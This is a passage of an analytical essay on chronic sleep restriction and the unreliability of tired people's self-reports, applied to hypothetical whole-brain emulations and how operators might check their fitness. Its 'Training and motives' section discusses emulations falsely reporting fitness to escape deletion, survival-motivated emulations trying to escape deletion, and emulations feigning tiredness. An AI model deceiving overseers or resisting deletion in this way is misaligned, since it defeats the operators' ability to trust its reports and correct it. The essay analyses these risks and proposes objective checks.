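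The steps on the rating scales could also be wider in the middle than at the bottom, which would make a steady increase in sleepiness look like a plateau. The ratings from Van Dongen's volunteers who went entirely without sleep are evidence against this, because they rose well past the levels at which the restricted groups' ratings leveled off on the same scales.

Masking is a more plausible explanation. People who are talking, moving about or eager to finish a test may not notice how sleepy they are until they sit down in a quiet room. Verhoef's team suspected this in its field study. But if activity hid the same amount of sleepiness every day, ratings would be lower overall and would still keep rising. To produce a plateau, masking would have to get stronger as sleepiness built up, for instance because people learned to keep busy or tried harder to stay alert.

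### What would correct the ratings

The explanations differ most clearly in what should happen when a tired person gets better information. Researchers could show her today's score beside her rested score, give her a properly rested day for comparison, or ask her to sit quietly for a few minutes before rating her sleepiness.

| Explanation | Today's score beside a rested score | A rested day for comparison | Sitting quietly first |
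|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting reference point | Sleepiness ratings may rise if it reminds her of feeling rested | She rates later short nights as worse | Ratings still level off |
| Fast and slow processes | Better performance judgement, same sleepiness rating | No lasting change in ratings | Ratings still level off |
| Impaired monitoring | Better performance judgement while the feedback lasts | Little change | Little change |
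| Unstable attention | Better estimate of lapses, same sleepiness rating | Little change | Lapses remain hard to notice |
| Masking | Little change in sleepiness ratings | Little change | Ratings are higher and keep rising over the days |

Seeing their reaction times on the PVT evidently does not stop people's sleepiness ratings from levelling off. But few people could work out from a hundred separate reaction times that they had lapsed five times more than last week.

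None of the main restriction experiments, from Van Dongen's onwards, compared volunteers who saw their rested scores with volunteers who didn't. Researchers could test this directly by limiting two groups to 4 hours in bed a night for two weeks and showing only one group its daily lapses next to its rested average. Both groups would rate their sleepiness and estimate their lapses before seeing any of that session's results. If only the estimates improved, the volunteers had probably been describing their sleepiness correctly. If the sleepiness ratings also rose, a shifted reference point would become a more likely explanation.

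The second result would still be ambiguous, since someone who has just learned that she is doing badly may report more sleepiness only because that seems the sensible answer. Researchers could control for this by showing a third group invented scores that declined similarly, whatever the group's real performance. If this group's sleepiness ratings rose as much as those of the group given real scores, the rise would be weak evidence that anyone had become better at noticing how sleepy they were.

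## What the findings imply for an emulated mind's own reports

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) explain that an ordinary simulation only has to produce the right outward results, whereas an emulation of a particular person's brain also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. To make an emulation, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software and run it with a simulated or robotic body.

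Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a collection of views from MIT brain researchers, reports that hundreds of scientists took six years to map a fly's brain. Researchers expect a mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. Scientists have the complete wiring diagram of a one-millimetre worm but have not been able to emulate its brain activity, so a wiring diagram is evidently not enough. Even optimistic forecasts put the first human emulation in the 2040s.

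Some people concerned with AI safety have hoped that emulations of trusted people could do or supervise important work while AI becomes more powerful. In 2026 this looks unlikely, because human-level AI will probably arrive first and cost far less to run. By rough estimates, running one emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 of today's high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. An operator paying by the hour would have a strong reason to keep the emulation awake.

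### Rest and long work in writing about emulations

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a series of levels that a brain model might reach. At the third level, the model produces a good range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep and wakefulness. By this standard, an emulation that sleeps is working properly.

Sandberg and Bostrom also note that the growth of new neurons takes more than a week to matter, so engineers could probably leave it out of an emulation that only has to work faithfully for a few days and doesn't need to consolidate long-term memories. The effects of short nights also build up over days and weeks, so engineers who checked an emulation for only a few days could easily miss a mistake in how it responds to two weeks of short sleep.

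Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a future economy in which emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. He expects them to work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day, a day as the em experiences it. They need not suffer physical exhaustion, but they could still need sleep. Copies called "spurs" do most of the work. They begin at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close, and many of their tasks take about an hour.

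Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites Van Dongen's 2003 experiment as evidence that fatigue affects how much people get done. He suggests that an operator regularly save an emulation's state, find the most productive state, run a fresh copy of it for each short task, and delete each copy when it finishes. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks of under an hour. For a longer job, the emulation could first learn what it needed to know, and the operator would then save a new state to copy for each part of the work.

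Copies that last an hour would not have time to accumulate short nights, but they would inherit any sleep loss in the saved state. An operator who chose that state by asking the emulation when it felt best might pick one from the second week of short nights, when its attention was still getting worse even though it had felt much the same for days. Choosing by measured output, as Shulman proposes, is safer, but the operator would have to measure it over a long enough period. A copy in the state of Cohen's volunteers soon after a long sleep might be fine for an hour's work but unsafe for a 12-hour day.

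### The argument and its premises

The human experiments don't show what an emulation would report about itself, and there are no emulations to test, so any conclusion is an inference. It depends on four premises:

1. Over repeated short nights, people's performance keeps declining after their sleepiness ratings have nearly stopped rising.
2. When people say they are fit to work, they rely largely on how sleepy they feel, or on something else that misses the continuing decline.
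3. A faithful emulation judges itself in the same way as the person it copies.
4. The emulation loses sleep in a way that resembles repeated short nights.

If all four hold, an emulation's claim to be fit, late in a long run of work, is weak evidence that it is.

The first premise has good support. The second is much less certain, because direct tests of performance judgements gave mixed results and few were done after many nights of short sleep.

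The third premise follows almost from the definition of an emulation, because a model that recognised its own impairment better than the original person did would be less faithful in that respect. Linssen and Koene (2025) apply the same reasoning to dyslexia in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, where they expect the emulation of a dyslexic person to be dyslexic too.

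But an emulation could be faithful in most ways and still get this wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for a brain model, and most of the experts at their workshop thought a level between the fourth and the sixth would be enough. The sixth includes the concentrations of chemical messengers, but only the seventh adds those of proteins, including the receptors the messengers act on.

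One candidate mechanism, still speculative, is that people feel sleepy because of the concentration of adenosine, while their performance slowly declines because the number of adenosine receptors grows. If so, a sixth-level emulation would reproduce the sleepiness but keep the number of receptors fixed as it was on the day of the scan. Its performance would level off along with its sleepiness, so its reports would be more accurate than the original person's. A model that left out the cause of the sleepiness but kept the cause of the decline would feel fine while its performance got worse.

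### Four ways to handle sleep

The fourth premise depends on what the operator does about sleep.

| What the operator does | Closest human evidence | Value of a report of "fit" |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates normal sleep in full | Rested control groups | About the same as from a rested person |
| Simulates sleep but cuts it short | Groups with 4 or 6 h in bed | Low after the first few days |
| Blocks sleep and changes nothing else | People who stayed awake for up to 88 h | Better at first, unknown after several days |
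| Redesigns the brain model so that it doesn't need sleep | None | Doesn't show whether the redesign worked |

The argument largely fails for an emulation that gets full sleep. Belenky's 9-hour group performed steadily throughout the experiment. The emulation would still make the ordinary mistakes of a rested person, and those are not trivial. Sundelin's rested volunteers knew which half of the group they belonged to only 59% of the time.

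The operator would also have to provide real sleep. Switching the program off for eight hours gives the emulation no rest, because nothing in the model changes while it is off. The emulation's simulated surroundings would need a light-dark cycle that matches its subjective day, or its body clock could drift out of sync with its working hours, as a night-shift worker's does.

The state of the brain at the time of the scan could matter too. Ulrich points out in *Brain Health and Brain Emulation* that a scan records a brain's deficits along with everything else, but Sandberg and Bostrom expect scanning to lose some short-lived information, such as the chemical messengers spreading between cells. If the feeling of sleepiness depends on those messengers and the slow decline in performance depends on something more durable, the emulation of a chronically tired person could start up without feeling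 sleepy and still perform badly. A week or two of long simulated nights before its first day of work would be a sensible precaution.

The human evidence applies most directly when the operator simulates sleep but cuts it short. At $40,000 an hour and normal speed, eight hours of sleep cost $320,000 a night. Reducing the time in bed from 8 hours to 6 gives 18 waking hours instead of 16, a gain of 12.5%, and reducing it to 4 gives a gain of 25%. The operator would see the extra hours immediately. But if the emulation responded as Van Dongen's volunteers did, its performance would worsen from day to day, and asking it how it felt would reveal little of the decline after the first few days.

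To block sleep altogether, an operator would have to keep waking the emulation or suppress the circuits that start sleep, because an otherwise unchanged brain model would tend to fall asleep by itself. If this resembles keeping a person awake, the emulation would probably report more and more sleepiness for at least three days, as Van Dongen's sleepless group did. During that time, its reports would probably be more useful than those of an emulation restricted to short nights.

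It is unclear how long this would last. Baranski's volunteers began to overestimate their performance on one task after 54 hours awake. None of the experiments on ratings or performance judgements kept people awake for more than 88 hours, so they can't show what an emulation would say after a sleepless week. An operator might also suppress the feeling of sleepiness, for example by simulating a very effective stimulant. The emulation would then stop complaining whether or not its performance had improved.

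That possibility is also the main difficulty with the fourth case. If engineers removed the need for sleep, the emulation could not be short of it, and the human findings would not apply. But an emulation that doesn't need sleep and one that merely can't feel sleepy would both report that they were wide awake. Only their performance would distinguish them, perhaps not until weeks later. Engineers might well remove only the feeling by mistake and think they had succeeded, because the emulation would say it was wide awake as soon as they asked.

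Such a redesign carries other risks. Shulman expects most experimental changes to a brain model to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and he warns that competition could force people to adopt risky changes that raise productivity. Ulrich says that an emulation treated for disease would no longer work exactly like the scanned brain. The same would be true of a redesigned emulation, so evidence about how well the original person judged herself would be a poor guide to how well the emulation judges itself.

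Linssen and Koene also mention that running an emulation for a long time with too little detail might damage it. This damage could build up without any sleep loss. Tired people at least know what sleepiness feels like, but the emulation might have no feeling that corresponds to the damage.

### Two weeks in twenty minutes

An emulation could run faster than a human brain. Hanson takes a thousand times human speed as typical in the future economy he describes. At that speed, an emulation would live through fourteen subjective days in about 20 minutes.

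The first emulations would probably be far slower. Thousands of chips would all have to finish each tiny step of the calculation before any could start the next, which may limit current hardware to about five times human speed.

| Subjective time | Real time at 5 times human speed | Real time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-minute PVT | 2 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| A 12-hour working day | 2.4 hours | 43 seconds |
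| One day and night | 4.8 hours | 86 seconds |
| 14 days | 2.8 days | 20 minutes |

At five times human speed, a supervisor could still follow an emulation's decline over most of a week's work if she knew what to measure. At a thousand times, if she checked on the emulation once an hour, it would live through nearly six weeks between checks. In people, sleepiness ratings rise most in the first day or two of short nights, which the emulation would live through in less than three minutes. A supervisor who started watching five minutes into the job would see ratings only from the fourth day onwards, when they may already have levelled off, and would have no earlier ratings to compare them with.

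Automatic tests would avoid this problem, since software could give the emulation a full ten-minute PVT in 0.6 seconds of real time and stop the emulation if its score fell too far. Another emulation running at the same speed could also supervise it. But if the supervisor kept the same short hours, it might become just as inattentive and feel just as confident, so the operator would need to keep it properly rested.

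### What a report of "fit" is worth

Suppose that, at some point in a long job, half of all emulations are impaired. Suppose also that 80% of the impaired ones and 95% of the others say they are fit. These percentages are only illustrative. Out of 200 emulations, the answers would be:

| | Say "fit" | Say "unfit" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unimpaired | 95 | 5 | 100 |
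| Total | 175 | 25 | 200 |

Of the 175 emulated minds that say they are fit, 80 (about 46%) are impaired. The operator started with a probability of 50%, so she learns almost nothing from this answer. Of the 25 that say they are unfit, 20 (80%) are impaired. She should therefore take "unfit" seriously and not be reassured by "fit".

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of impairment by the impaired group's chance of giving a particular answer divided by the unimpaired group's chance of giving it. For "fit" this ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which hardly changes the odds. For "unfit" it is 0.20/0.05, or 4.

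The result depends on how often impaired emulations recognise their condition. If only half of them said they were fit, as might happen during the first days without any sleep, the probability of impairment after a report of "fit" would fall to about 34%. The result also depends on how common impairment is. If only 10% of emulations were impaired, and the original percentages applied, a report of "unfit" would raise the probability of impairment to only 31%. Most emulations that said they were unfit would then be fine, although a 31% risk could still be too high for dangerous work.

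Asking again would help only if each answer added new information. Ten independent reports of "fit" would lower the probability of impairment from 50% to about 15%. But an emulation that can't feel its impairment will probably give the same answer every time, and so will its copies. If a thousand copies of one saved state always agreed, a thousand reports of "fit" would leave the probability at 46%, the same as after one report.

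### Checks that don't depend on self-report

The simplest alternative is to limit subjective hours awake, both in a single day and over several weeks. Airlines limit duty hours and require pilots to declare themselves fit, but they often have to guess how long a pilot slept. An emulation's software could record its sleep exactly. Copies would have to inherit the count, because a copy of someone who has been awake for 20 hours has, in effect, been awake for 20 hours too.

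An hours limit could also suit emulations better than it suits people. People differ so much in how they cope with sleep loss that one limit fits many of them badly, whereas copies of the same emulation start with the same brain. Researchers could measure that brain's tolerance for sleep loss once and apply the result to every copy, at least until different experiences had changed them. But in the fourth case nobody would know what limit to set, because the engineers would have changed the brain in an unprecedented way.

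The operator could also give objective tests. Linssen and Koene recommend a broad set, including tests of reaction time, working memory and planning, to check how closely an emulation resembles the original person, though they regard even a comprehensive set as necessary but not sufficient. The operator could repeat the tests during a long job to check for decline, but practice could hide it, as it did on arithmetic in Van Dongen's 4-hour group. A tired emulation might also try harder because it knew it was taking a test. Hanson imagines that ems will agree to spend some of their time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality, and an operator could use those to test them on what seems to be ordinary work.

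The operator could control for practice by saving a copy of the emulation when it was well rested and starting that copy two weeks later. Both versions would then take a test that neither had seen before. Because they began as the same person and have had equal practice, sleep loss would be a much more likely explanation if the version that kept working did worse, though boredom or some other effect of the two weeks could also play a part. No human experiment can make this comparison, because a person can't take the same test for the first time both rested and short of sleep. The operator could also run several copies of each version to average out chance differences in their scores.

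Job performance is harder to compare, because the working emulation has two more weeks of experience than the saved copy. Suppose it handled 100 cases a day at first and now handles 105, but would handle 120 with the same experience and enough sleep. It looks 5% better than the saved copy but handles 12.5% fewer cases than it could. To discover this, the operator would have to copy the working emulation, let the copy sleep until it recovers, and compare the two. Judging by Belenky's volunteers, even three 8-hour nights might not be enough for it to recover.

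The two versions should also have been awake for the same length of time and be at the same point in the body clock. If the operator tested both soon after waking, she might find no difference, as Cohen did with people two hours after a long sleep. It would be better to test both over a whole working day, because a claim to be fit is partly a prediction about how the rest of the day will go.

Researchers could use the same method to study self-assessment by asking a sleep-restricted emulation to estimate how many more lapses it would have than its rested copy on the same test, then counting both copies' lapses. The emulation would only have to compare itself with its own copy, whereas Sundelin's volunteers had to compare themselves with strangers.

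### Reading the emulation's state directly

An operator may not need to ask an emulation how it feels. Sandberg and Bostrom describe system software that would collect diagnostic information while the emulation ran. Linssen and Koene note that all of an emulation's brain activity would be easily accessible, making its memories and mental states comparatively easy to read.

An operator could have a complete record of an emulated brain's activity and still not know which part of it indicates that attention is failing. Much of the appeal of emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom present it, is that engineers could copy the parts of a brain without understanding how the whole produces thought. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that researchers can't yet decode the meaning of nerve signals in general.

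The usual measure of homeostatic sleep pressure, the slow brain waves of deep sleep, levelled off in Van Dongen's volunteers much as their sleepiness ratings did. An operator who chose sleep pressure as the obvious quantity to monitor, and relied on this measure, would miss the same worsening impairment that the emulation fails to notice in itself.

Researchers could look for a better measure by comparing the brain activity of rested and sleep-restricted copies with their test scores. With so many copies and complete recordings, they would have a much better chance of finding one than they have with human volunteers, which I think is the strongest reason to expect the problem to be temporary. But they would first need the objective tests to establish which copies were impaired, and they would have to repeat the work after any major change to the brain model.

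### Training and motives

Operators might instead train an emulation to judge its own performance more accurately. They could ask it to predict its test scores, show it the actual scores beside its rested ones, and repeat this over many subjective weeks. None of the main sleep-restriction experiments tested this kind of feedback on people.

Shulman suggests trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and keeping those that perform best. In principle, operators could select for accurate self-assessment in the same way. The emulation might learn only a rule, such as subtracting 10% from its estimate after a week of short nights. That would be useful while its schedule stayed the same, but it could fail after an unusual week or a change to the software. Operators would have to keep testing the emulation to check that the rule still worked. They would also have to keep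 the trained version, since restoring an earlier saved state would erase the training.

An emulation also has a motive to claim falsely that it is fit if the operator will delete it and start a fresh copy as soon as it admits to being tired. Shulman expects emulations that care mainly about their own survival to try to escape deletion. He contrasts them with members of a "superorganism", a group of related copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such copies would have less reason to hide fatigue, though they might still fail to notice it.

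Dishonesty would make a report of "fit" even less informative. Suppose that pressure from the operator led 98% of impaired emulations and 99.5% of unimpaired ones to say they were fit. If an emulation was equally likely to be impaired or unimpaired before it reported, a report of "fit" would leave the probability of impairment at just under 50%. The rare reports of "unfit" would still raise it to 80%, because impaired emulations would remain four times as likely to make them.

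Emulations could also pretend to be unfit to get a rest. Linssen and Koene point out that test-takers may try to look either better or worse than they are, and that good tests include ways of detecting inconsistent or exaggerated answers. Reaction-time tests offer some further protection, though they are better at exposing false claims of fitness than false claims of tiredness, because slow responses are easier to fake than fast ones.

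### Consent and the welfare of test copies

Many of these checks would create additional minds. A copy of a tired emulation might be a person who starts life exhausted, spends ten minutes on a monotonous test and then ceases to exist. Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement on the moral status of emulations, or on which mental capacities would give them that status. If emulations have the same status as people, running thousands of these tests could be a much greater wrong than letting one emulation work while tired.

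Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a short-lived copy as choosing not to remember part of themselves, rather than as death. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer took the opposite view. As Shulman recognises, the survey was about someone who continues as a copy. It did not cover deleting one copy while another carries on, which is what would happen after a test.

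An emulation could consent before the operator copied it, but it would be well rested when it agreed, and the copy that took the test might feel much worse and change its mind. An emulation may also agree to continue working longer hours after two weeks of short nights because it feels only slightly sleepy and assumes its work is still good. Before asking, the operator should at least show it how its work compares with that of its rested copy.

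Operators could do less harm by storing test copies instead of deleting them, or by letting them sleep and return to normal life. They could also run a few tests to find a safe limit on working hours and then rely on that limit. Giving emulations a full night's sleep would avoid most of the need for testing, but it would take up roughly a third of their running time.

Operators would still have a reason to ask emulations how sleepy they feel. If the explanation based on fast and slow processes is right, Van Dongen's volunteers described their sleepiness accurately while their performance got worse. Similar reports from an emulation would be poor evidence that it was fit to work, but they could be the best available evidence about whether it was suffering. An emulation that says it is miserable deserves a rest even if its reaction times are perfect.
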